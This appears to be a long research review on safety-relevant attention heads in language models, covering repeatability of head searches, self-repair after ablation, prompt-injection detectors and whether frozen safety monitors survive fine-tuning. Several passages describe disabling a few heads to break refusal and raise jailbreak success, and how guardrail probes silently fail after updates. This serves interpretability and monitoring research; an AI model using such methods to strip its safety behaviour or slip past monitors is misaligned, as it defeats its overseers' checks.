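*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for a "safety region", a set of parameters that directly influences safety behaviour. Changing the region must change that behaviour, the change must leave the model's other abilities intact, and researchers must find the same region whichever collection of harmful requests they use, which the paper calls "convergent identifiability". Earlier work had mostly checked the first two conditions. When Li and colleagues tested the third on four search methods, they found no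 stable, dataset-independent region. The methods looked for individual weights, neurons, whole layers and LoRA weights, so the result doesn't apply directly to attention heads.

Li and colleagues offer several explanations. Safety may depend on components spread through the model that vary with the input, or the region may have no sharp boundary. Other neurons may also compensate when researchers freeze the ones they have found. Or a well-defined region may exist that current methods are too weak to find. If so, a better search would produce a dependable list for monitoring, which it might not do under the other explanations. Li and colleagues do not choose between these explanations, and they say their findings do not negate the methods' demonstrated effectiveness in particular settings.

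Bali and colleagues raise a different concern that would remain even if every search of a model gave the same result. They argue that unless researchers check separately trained copies, reported circuits "risk being stochastic artifacts", or accidents of one training run. Such accidents would undermine a general theory of how language models refuse. They matter less for monitoring one model, because a head that got its role by chance can still support refusal in that model and in versions fine-tuned from it.

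### What each view predicts

Each view may be right about a different kind of change. Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b could share safety heads because they share a base model. A new training run of the same design could put equivalent heads elsewhere, and a different ablation method could produce a different list of safety heads for each of these models.

Some papers support more than one view. Bali and colleagues' residual-stream evidence supports the same-function view, and their warning about single models supports the measurement view. Zhou and colleagues favour the same-heads view, but their two ablation methods disagree, which supports the measurement view. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), a pattern in how refusal probes transfer was already present in base models and survived fine-tuning, which fits the idea that pre-training lays the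 groundwork. In the same paper, the heads most associated with refusal sat in late layers in the Llama and Qwen models but were spread more widely in Gemma, which fits the idea that a function's location varies between models.

| Change | Same-heads view | Same-function view | Measurement view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Same heads, different strength | Function survives; some heads may trade roles | Lists may differ no more than repeat searches of one model |
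| Quantization | Same heads, nearly the same strength | Function survives; little reason for heads to move | Small shifts in rank may be noise |
| New seed | No prediction | Similar function in other heads | Some reported heads have no counterpart |
| Larger model | No prediction | Similar algorithm, often with more heads | A result from one model may not generalize |
| Frozen monitor | Works on versions with the same base | Fails if heads or coordinates move, unless someone translates it | Reliability unknown until someone tests it on the new version |

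Several of these entries go beyond what the views' supporters tested. The quantization row, for example, is inferred from the logic of each view, because none of the head studies behind them compared a model with a quantized version of itself. The views differ little on quantization and much more on fine-tuning and frozen monitors, which are left unchanged after the model is updated.

### The disputed questions

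The most basic dispute is whether a ranking of heads is repeatable in an unchanged model. Li and colleagues found different regions when they used different sets of harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues report that the heads they found by flattening attention were fairly consistent across datasets, while those they found by shrinking outputs varied more. Without a repeatability check, a comparison before and after an update is hard to interpret. If two searches of the same model share only six of their top ten heads, sharing six after fine-tuning is no evidence that fine-tuning changed which heads matter. High overlap can also mislead, because a search with a consistent bias may pick the same wrong heads both times.

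Researchers also disagree about whether ablation measures importance. When they remove a component, later components often partly compensate, an effect called self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that ablation can therefore understate a component's importance and misattribute its role. They argue that the apparent repair comes from components that were already working against the removed one, not from backups that switch on. If so, fine-tuning could change a head's ablation score by altering a component that opposes it, without changing the head itself. Low scores can also mislead. In GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that known backup heads ranked near the bottom under ordinary ablation, but near the top once the primary heads were removed. These results come from true-or-false judgements and the name task, not from refusal.

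Whether training is judged to reweight heads (gating) or replace them (rewiring) depends partly on the thresholds researchers choose. Pandere and colleagues decided in advance to count a Jaccard overlap above 0.6 as high and one below 0.3 as low. For two top-ten lists, gating therefore requires at least eight shared heads and rewiring at most four, while five to seven is undecided. The rule works less well when a circuit grows. Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 heads in the base model and one of 175 in versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, which contained roughly all of the original. Even if every original head had survived, the overlap would be 72/175, or 0.41, which is undecided. Heads can also stay important while the connections between them change. Pandere and colleagues measure connections separately, but under their rule a change in connections alone can't change the verdict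 from gating to rewiring.

Researchers disagree about whether separately trained models converge, and the answer may depend on what they compare. Bali and colleagues compared heads by their attention patterns, but they compared residual streams using centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure that ignores rotation. Two residual streams could score as identical even if one were a rotated copy of the other, with different numbers in every position. Some of the gap in similarity between heads and residual streams may therefore come from the measures and not from the models.

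Finally, a signal may survive an update in a form that the old monitor can't detect. Tsatsos found that old probes kept working after instruction tuning and distillation (fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs). But *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that fine-tuning often made frozen probes much less accurate. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the signal had usually moved rather than disappeared. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Duan's steadiest probes used XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, and Tsatsos trained on the same set.

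In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) add that a probe can still rank prompts correctly when its alarm threshold no longer works. If an update raises every prompt's score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. In their most extreme case, the false-alarm rate rose from about 1% to 15% with almost no change in AUROC. All three studies used probes on the residual stream, but a head-based detector with a fixed threshold, such as Attention Tracker, could fail in the same way.

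## Whether different searches find the same heads in one model

A change in the list of important heads after fine-tuning is hard to interpret without knowing how much the list varies when researchers search one unchanged model with different prompts or a different scoring method. There is little direct evidence on this for safety heads. Most measurements come from injection detectors, or from searches for individual weights, neurons or connections between components.

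### Two ways of disabling a head

Zhou and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They ablated heads in Llama-2-7b-chat in two ways, by flattening attention weights and by shrinking outputs, and the resulting lists of the top ten heads barely overlapped. The list from flattening also changed less across sets of harmful requests.

Shrinking outputs can identify heads that affect safety. When Zhou and colleagues searched separately for each request, shrinking the outputs of four heads raised the attack success rate on JailbreakBench by 0.45. When they chose four heads for the whole dataset, the rate did not change. One explanation is that this method finds heads that matter for particular requests and differ between requests, which would also make its dataset-level list unstable. Flattening was not always the stronger intervention. In Vicuna-7b, dataset-level groups of one to five heads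 raised the rate on MaliciousInstruct by an average of 0.11 under flattening and 0.13 under shrinking.

By contrast, the top-ten lists for Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b overlapped considerably under either ablation method. Changing the method within one model therefore altered the list more than switching between two models with different fine-tuning. This supports the view that fine-tuning leaves safety heads in place, but only for heads found with the same method in both models.

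### Different sets of harmful requests

Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of harmful requests affects which "safety regions" a search finds. They used four published search methods, none of which scores attention heads. They ran each method on its original dataset and on nine new samples of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection. The datasets held 100 to 2,000 examples, depending on the method, and most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

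They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the number of components found in all ten regions divided by the number found in at least one. This extends the Jaccard overlap to more than two lists. They repeated the calculation after removing components that also ranked as important for harmless requests. The table gives the range across models and settings. SNIP and Wanda are two scores from one of the four methods.

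| Search | What it selects | IoU of ten regions | IoU after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Individual weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Individual weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of weight matrices | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in LoRA matrices | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The remaining method, SafeLayer, looks for a run of consecutive layers. Its first stage gave consistent results across datasets, but Li and colleagues could not reproduce the second stage, which is supposed to narrow the range to a specific set of layers.

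A ten-way overlap is much stricter than the pairwise overlaps used in other work on attention heads. Suppose ten regions of equal size share 90% of their contents, and the other 10% of each is unique to it. Any two regions then have an IoU (Jaccard overlap) of 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, but the IoU of all ten is 0.9/1.9, or 0.47. Some of the mid-range figures in the table could therefore come from searches that agree fairly well in pairs.

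Random variation between samples does not explain all of the disagreement. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Li and colleagues added SafeNeuron's datasets one at a time and tracked the IoU after removal. The nine new samples were almost identical in content, and adding one of them last reduced the IoU by only 3.3%. Adding the original dataset last reduced it by 23.7%, and that dataset covered slightly different content. They also built datasets that each covered a single type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. Datasets with more similar content gave more similar regions for SNIP and Wanda, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77, but the correlation was weak for SafeNeuron, at 0.12 to 0.28.

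Li and colleagues leave open whether the model has no well-defined safety region or current methods cannot find it. The sharp fall in the last column is consistent with both explanations. Much of the agreement came from components that the model also uses for harmless requests, and the rest may truly vary or just be hard to measure. If no such region exists because the components that matter depend on the request, a monitor built on one list would cover only requests like those used to make it. Attention heads may be easier to identify reliably, since a model has about a thousand of them, compared with billions of weights. Zhou and colleagues' flattening list was steady, which suggests the same, but nobody has run the ten-dataset test on heads.

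### Presence, success and the direction of attention

For prompt injection, the list of heads also depends on what the researchers try to predict. In Qwen3-8B, *BASIS* found about 10 heads that detect an injection and 100 to 300 that predict whether it succeeds. It found a similar split in Mistral-Nemo on a summarization task, with 7 heads for presence and 149 for success. The 7 were mostly in early layers, and all of them put a smaller share of their attention on the instruction when an injection was present. The 149 were mainly in middle and late layers, and the share rose in some and fell in others. The two signals are not interchangeable, since across six models the score for presence predicted success with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the probe trained to predict success.

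The number of heads each probe selects depends partly on how strongly it is penalized for using more of them. *BASIS* set this penalty to 1,200 for the presence probe and 20 for the success probe. On one task, detection stayed perfect as a rising penalty removed most of the heads, and it failed only once no useful heads remained. Many heads therefore carry the same information, so a small change in the data could change which ones the search keeps. A second penalty term is meant to reduce this instability, but changing only the formula that summarizes each head's attention still moved the number of presence heads in Qwen3-8B between 7 and 16, with no loss of accuracy.

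Attention Tracker, which selects heads by a different rule, also averaged an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models in the same tests. Two detectors can therefore be equally accurate without using the same heads. A detector may also keep working after an update because the signal is redundant, even if several of its heads have changed.

On AgentDojo, some heads in Qwen2-1.5B attended more to the user's instruction under attack, and Attention Tracker's rule excludes them. Kawasaki and Lee trained a classifier on all the heads, and the excluded heads had 27% of its total squared weight on AgentDojo, compared with at most 3.6% on the other datasets. The AgentDojo training set was small, and about a quarter of the heads did not keep a consistent direction when Kawasaki and Lee resampled it. The evidence is therefore stronger for the excluded heads as a group than for any one of them.

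*Heads of Security* describes a different group, heads that turn towards untrusted text. Here the shift comes from gates trained to make the model resist injections, so it does not show how heads in an unmodified model respond to an attack. The paper tests the gates on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B by asking it to summarize emails and flag any injected instructions:

- Without gates, the model flagged 11% of injections.
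- With only the gates that turn heads towards untrusted text, it flagged 28%.
- With only the gates that turn heads away from it, it flagged 4%.
- With all the gates, it flagged 3%.

The model obeyed the injection in fewer than 1% of cases in every version. Heads that help a model report an injection may therefore differ from those that help it resist one, and a search for one group could miss the other.

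### Resampling the prompts

The most systematic measurements of search noise concern circuits for simple language tasks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied a widely used method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). To score each connection between components, EAP-IG takes the change in the connection's signal between a normal prompt and an altered one, and multiplies it by the output's average sensitivity to that signal over a series of steps between the two prompts. The highest-scoring connections form the circuit.

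Méloux and colleagues created 100 versions of each dataset by drawing prompts at random with replacement (bootstrapping), and ran the search on each version. Two circuits from the same model had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Circuits varied more in Llama-3.2-1B than in the older and smaller GPT-2 small. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B was about as variable as the base version.

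Changing the settings of the search could have a larger effect. In one task, the instruction-tuned Llama had to complete a sentence with a year later than the one in the prompt. With one combination of settings, the search found a circuit of 10 connections, which shared three with the most typical circuit of 28, an overlap of 0.086. Yet the two circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well, each differing from the full model on about a fifth of the prompts. In a task that required the right name, one circuit shared a single connection with the typical one, an overlap of 0.071. That figure is less informative, because the circuits for this task were tiny and gave a different answer from the full model on at least about 70% of prompts.

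Part of the variation comes from approximation and part from the model. Méloux and colleagues also measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, by intervening on it, and the effect still varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. Under edge attribution patching, the simpler method on which EAP-IG builds, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the prompts are independent, averaging over 100 of them gives a standard error of about 5% of the mean for the exact measurement and often more than 10% for edge attribution patching. That is precise enough to identify a dominant connection but not to rank two with similar scores.

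Better scoring reduces some of the variation between circuits found from different prompt samples. EAP-IG scores a connection as if its signal changed evenly between the two prompts being compared. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) replaces it with CEAP, which weights each step between the prompts by how much the signal changed. Wu et al. ran both methods on four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, using GPT-2 and Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and reproduced the models' behaviour about as well.

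CEAP did not remove the effect of wording. When GPT-2 small had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups barely overlapped. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, so it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task. Méloux and colleagues found much less sensitivity to wording, with an average overlap of 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased prompts. But they did not paraphrase the verb task, and while Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt separately, they averaged scores over whole datasets, which can give a stable result even when each wording uses its own circuit.

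If refusal works the same way, prompt format could distort comparisons between a base model and its chat version. Researchers often give the base model plain text and the chat model its official template, so some of the difference between the two lists of heads could come from the template. Using the same format for both models would show how much.

### The same-model control

A persistence study therefore needs to report agreement between searches of the same model as well as between searches of different models. Kawasaki and Lee made this kind of comparison across datasets, but not across model versions. They trained their injection classifier on 200 resamples of each dataset and used cosine similarity to compare the weights it gave to the heads in Qwen2-1.5B. A similarity of 1 means the same pattern of weights, and 0 means no relation.

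The weights of classifiers trained on resamples of one dataset had similarities of 0.77 to 0.99, while those of classifiers trained on different datasets ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The similarity of 0.53 between deepset and InjecAgent falls within the range found among resamples of InjecAgent alone (0.50 to 0.94), so it is not clear evidence that the two datasets rely on different heads. The weights for AgentDojo had a similarity of at most 0.17 with those for any other dataset, well below the 0.54 to 0.94 found among its own resamples, so that difference is probably real.

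For a model update, researchers could draw two separate sets of prompts from the same source and run the search on both sets in both versions, keeping the ablation method, prompt format and list length fixed. Suppose the two searches of the old version share eight of their top ten heads, as do the two searches of the new one. If the old and new lists share seven, there is little sign that training changed which heads matter, but if they share only three, it probably did. Each model needs more than one pair of searches, since the AgentDojo range shows how widely repeated results can vary.

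Because the score could be consistently biased, counting harmful answers after ablation provides a separate check. Zhou and colleagues flattened the attention pattern of each of Llama-2-7b-chat's 1,024 heads in turn and counted the model's harmful answers. The same few heads had the largest effect on both JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct. This is the best evidence that the model's most important safety heads do not depend on the scoring formula or on one set of requests, though it covers only one model and one kind of ablation.

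Repeating that test for every update would take a lot of compute, because it needs generated answers for every head. An approach that uses less compute is to shortlist heads in each version with a fast score, combine the two shortlists, and ablate every head on the combined list in both versions with new prompts. Testing only the old version's shortlist would show whether those heads had lost their effect, but would miss any other head that had taken over the role.

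## Self-repair: what happens when a head is removed

Ablating a head accurately measures its importance only if the rest of the model works as before. But later components often compensate for part of the removed head's effect, which is called self-repair. The main experiments on self-repair used simple language tasks and ordinary text, not refusal or prompt injection.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

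Wang and colleagues discovered the effect while checking their circuit for supplying the right name in a sentence. They measured performance by the gap between the logits of the two names in the sentence. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Removing the three name mover heads that did most to widen this gap shrank it by only 5%, when it should have ruined the model's performance.

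They then searched the damaged model for the heads that now contributed most directly to the gap, and called the top eight "backup name movers". Before the removal, four of these heads already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two mainly copied the wrong name.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the removal with its own prompts, and the gap fell from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal output while the name movers were missing reduced the gap by a further 0.57. The change in the backups therefore helps to protect the answer and is not just a side effect of the damage.

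Some of the repair comes from the two negative name movers, which work by a different mechanism from the backups. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7, one of these negative name movers. When earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of the right name, so head 10.7 lowers that name's logit by less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative name movers.

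### The Hydra effect in a larger model

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They removed whole layers rather than single heads while running the model on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. To remove a layer, they replaced its output with its output on other prompts.

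One study compared two measures of an attention layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is removed and later layers are free to respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because later layers also lose information they would have used.

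Two changes explained the difference. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks that normally lower the preferred token's logit also lowered it less. For middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

A layer's direct effect predicted the compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from the MLP blocks. The most predictable repair was therefore reduced opposition from the MLP blocks rather than another attention layer taking over.

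Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout and it still showed self-repair, so dropout is not required. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may sometimes break components even without dropout, which would favour models that can cope with the loss.

### Partial and noisy repair of single heads

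*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested individual heads on ordinary text in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. It defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

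Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete on average. It varied widely from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms that contribute to self-repair and concluded that it probably has no single, simple explanation.

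One of these is LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. It divides the stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which gives a smaller factor S′ and so magnifies everything that remains. For a head in the last layer of a model with no later components to respond,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

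where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 12, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.24 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale has hidden almost half of the head's contribution, although no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this as a rough guide. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. They tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. LayerNorm's scaling favoured repair on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero.

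The other mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x, even though no other component has taken over the head's role.

A few neurons can account for much of this repair. In more than 40% of the cases examined for one Llama-7B head, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP block offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect. But the neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron had one of the ten strongest repair effects on more than 16% of the tokens, so a fixed list of repair neurons would miss much of the effect.

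Some components have no obvious backup. Rushing and Nanda noticed informally that models did not seem to compensate for the removal of some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a circuit from each of four models, then repeated the search that had identified it and found no compact replacement. A larger or more diffuse backup could still exist.

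### Repair as released opposition

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues proposed that apparent self-repair comes from responses already present in the intact model. An ordinary ablation shows only what a component does before and after the removal, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on from a component that always responds in proportion to the missing signal. They therefore varied the signal in steps.

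The study tested whether the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B could judge statements as true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed in only one attribute. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, carried 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

They then set the core to values between its normal activation and its activation on the partner statement. They call this setting the dose, λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's value. At λ = 0 it is halfway between and carries no information about which statement the model is reading. At each dose, they measured how much a later unit contributed to the correct verdict. The contribution approximately followed a straight line:

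E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit a counterweight if its γ is negative and a relay if its γ is positive.

Suppose own = 1 and γ = −3. In the intact model the unit contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it opposes the correct answer. With the signal removed, it contributes 1. An ablation study would appear to show an opponent being recruited as a helper, but the unit has followed the same rule throughout. Other values of "own" make the same response look like a different mechanism:

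| own | γ | Intact model (λ = 1) | Signal removed (λ = 0) | How the change looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −2 | +1 | An opponent has become a helper |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | +3 | A dormant backup has switched on |
| 4 | −3 | +1 | +4 | A weak helper has become a strong one |
| 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 | An opponent has stopped opposing |

The second row shows why this account is hard to distinguish from the one in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which describes backups as dormant until the primary heads fail. A unit whose "own" and γ cancel out in the intact model would look dormant in the same way. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also found that the backups responded more strongly as more name movers were removed, which fits either account. The accounts differ mainly in whether anything new switches on, and testing that requires intermediate doses.

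Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, mostly single neurons but also parts of attention heads' outputs. The slope was clearly different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. The strength of the response also correlated with how closely the core's output lined up with the later unit's input weights. This is further evidence that the response is part of the trained model and is not created by the ablation.

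They repeated the test on the name task in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads in the published circuit are in later layers, where a change to the core can reach them. Seven of them followed the law, all as counterweights. These included five backup name movers and head 10.7, whose slope of −0.89 was seven times as steep as the next steepest. Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when they added 10.7 to the core.

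The evidence has several limits:

- The four larger models performed only one task, with the answer read at a single token.
- Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output was linked to words for truth or falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not be typical.
- The line holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and the response levels off beyond that range.
- The test doses lay between the fitted ones, and a curve predicted them better than the line did. The test therefore shows a smooth response but not an exactly straight one.

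The neuron in the example also switches from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it more cleanly than most real neurons do. In all four neurons that Ahmad and colleagues feature, "own" was negative, so the neuron still opposed the correct verdict at a dose of zero. The Gemma neuron contributed about −0.94 in the intact model, −0.22 at a dose of zero and +0.51 when the signal was fully reversed.

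The results are good evidence that much of what looks like recruitment is a response the model already had, but they do not establish that all self-repair works this way. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate suggests. The mix of mechanisms may differ between a true-or-false task and ordinary text.

### Consequences for ablation tests

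Ablation can understate a head's importance. Suppose a head adds 5 to the correct answer's score, and the only unit that responds to it subtracts 3 (γ = −3). Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the measured drop is only 2. If fine-tuning then weakens the unit's response to γ = −1, the measured drop doubles to 4, even though the head has not changed.

Backup heads can have a larger measured effect than the heads they back up. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of both groups in GPT-2 small with outputs from an altered prompt, and measured an effect of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for their backups. When the calculation included runs that held later heads at their normal values, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. This correction does not always help. Across five tasks, holding all the eligible later heads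 fixed made the paper's search method less accurate in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B.

Rankings can also depend on the kind of ablation, because each kind gives a different dose. For example, a core neuron might have an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting the activation on the true statement to the average of 2 gives a dose of 0, which removes the signal. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its size. Replacing it with the activation from another prompt may barely change the signal if that prompt is true, or reverse it if that prompt is false.

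Even replacing a head's output with a standard average gives different doses on different prompts. On 40% of prompt pairs in GPT-2 small, it took head 9.6 outside the range where the law holds, compared with 8% for head 9.9. Differences in dose might help explain why Zhou and colleagues found different safety heads with their two ablation methods, but nobody has measured the doses in that experiment.

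Finally, because behaviour can survive the loss of a head, a model might perform as well after an update as before, even though one of its heads no longer has the same function. A behavioural test would not reveal the change, and a monitor that reads the head could fail without warning.

Rushing and Nanda are less concerned about self-repair when the aim is only to find a circuit's important parts. A few components matter far more than the rest, so partial repair seldom hides them, although it can cause borderline ones to be misclassified. Comparing a head's score before and after an update requires more precision, because a modest change in repair could be mistaken for a change in the head.

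### Whether safety heads are repaired

Applying these findings to safety heads is an inference, since none of these experiments measured how later components respond when a safety head is removed. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) provides some indirect support. It identified heads in reasoning models that suppress refusal, and removing a small fraction of heads cut harmful outputs to below 10%. Refusal therefore has opposing components too, but the paper did not test whether their opposition follows the dose law.

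Some removal experiments also had little effect. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) ablated each head of Qwen2.5-1.5B separately and found no change in refusal. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) removed up to 20 apparent safety heads from each of three models and reversed at most one refusal per model. Self-repair could explain these results, but so could a search that picked the wrong heads, or refusal that depends on many heads at once.

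However, Zhou and colleagues got Llama-2-7b-chat to answer most harmful requests by disabling one head per request, and Huang and colleagues broke refusal in several models by masking a small share of the heads. If self-repair occurred in those models, it was too weak to preserve refusal.

When repair is partial, removing a head can have a large or negligible effect on the model's answers, because a gradual change in a logit can change the answer abruptly. Suppose removing a head lowers the logit of a refusal by 2 after repair. A model that always picks the top-scoring token still refuses if refusal originally led the alternative by 4, but starts to comply if it led by 1.5. Two models could therefore have the same amount of repair but very different attack success rates.

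A more informative test would measure the refusal logit as well as the final answer. It would remove the head twice, once with later components free to respond and once with suspected backups held at their normal output. If refusal weakened much more in the second case, that would be evidence of repair. Holding every later head fixed would be a mistake, because a head that detects harmful content may affect refusal only through the heads that read its output.

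## Instruction tuning and safety tuning

Most chat models get both instruction tuning and safety tuning, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Each head keeps the same layer and index through this training, so researchers can compare the base and tuned versions head by head. They have done little of this for safety heads. The most detailed comparison covers heads that deal with false statements in a prompt, and most of the evidence on refusal concerns neurons and MLP blocks.

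### Two chat models with the same base

The most direct evidence on safety heads is the overlap that Zhou and colleagues found between Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b. They ranked each model's heads on the MaliciousInstruct requests and plotted both top-ten lists. They did not report how many heads the lists shared, so the overlap cannot be compared with figures from other studies.

The comparison also leaves out the base model. Some of the base model's heads may already have picked out harmful content, and both rounds of tuning then used them. Or some heads may only have been easy to adapt, and both rounds adapted the same ones. Either way, the base model shapes the outcome, as Zhou and colleagues conclude, but a researcher could find the safety heads before tuning only in the first case.

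Ranking the base model's own heads would help to settle this, but Ships, in its original form, measures how far ablation shifts a refusal, and base models seldom refuse. A prompt can make them refuse. When Zhou and colleagues gave the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B a set of rules and a few example exchanges, the models answered at most about 5% of the harmful requests in each collection. Both models could therefore recognise and decline harmful requests before any safety tuning. But the heads that matter under such a prompt may be the ones that process the rules and examples, so Zhou and colleagues leave out system prompts when they rank heads.

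### Restoring the base model's attention weights

Zhou and colleagues combined a base model's attention weights with an aligned model's other weights, mainly its MLP blocks. The resulting hybrid was almost as safe as the aligned model, so the changes that alignment training made outside attention were enough to produce most of the refusals.

The safety heads may still have behaved differently in the aligned model than in the base. A head's attention depends on the vectors it reads as well as on its own weights, and the hybrid keeps the aligned model's MLP blocks, which help determine those vectors. If a head gives each of three tokens a score of 1, each token gets a third of its attention. If a retrained MLP block then changes the harmful token's vector enough to raise its score to 4, that token gets 91%, although the head's own matrices have not changed. Heads in the earliest layers have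 less room to change in this way because only a few MLP blocks come before them. One of these is head 2.26, the most important safety head in Llama-2-7b-chat.

Alignment training may also have changed attention in ways that would have been enough on their own to produce refusals. A reverse hybrid, with the aligned model's attention weights and the base model's MLP blocks, would test this, but Zhou and colleagues did not report one. They also did not rank the heads of the hybrid they tested, which might refuse through different heads from the aligned model.

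An experiment on an artificial task supports the idea that refusal training reuses existing components. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes models that learned two copying tasks and were then fine-tuned to refuse one. Moving activations from a refused input into an accepted one showed that the refusal depended on the components that had mattered most after pre-training. With a balanced pre-training curriculum, these were the key inputs of the second layer's attention block. With an imbalanced one, they also included that block's values and the layer's MLP block. The balanced models tended to refuse the permitted task too, apparently because both tasks relied on the same components. The experiment treated the attention block as a unit, so it does not show what happened to single heads.

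### Heads that choose between the prompt and memory

Pandere and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. A typical prompt states that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then repeats the sentence without its last word. Completing it with "basketball" follows the prompt, while "soccer" reflects what the model learned in training. They used 764 such prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma, mostly about athletes and their sports. Both versions of a model received the same tokens, with no chat template, so prompt format can't explain any difference between their heads.

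Tuning made all three models much less likely to repeat the false statement. The effect nearly vanished when the same falsehood came in a longer passage with invented supporting evidence.

| Measure | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a short false statement, base → tuned | 68% → 26% | 65% → 22% | 87% → 37% |
| Follows a longer false passage, base → tuned | 98% → 95% | 100% → 88% | 100% → 99% |
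| Overlap of important heads | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Overlap of the top 50 connections | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

To score a head, Pandere and colleagues estimated how much a small change in its output would shift the difference

L = logit(prompt's answer) − logit(remembered answer)

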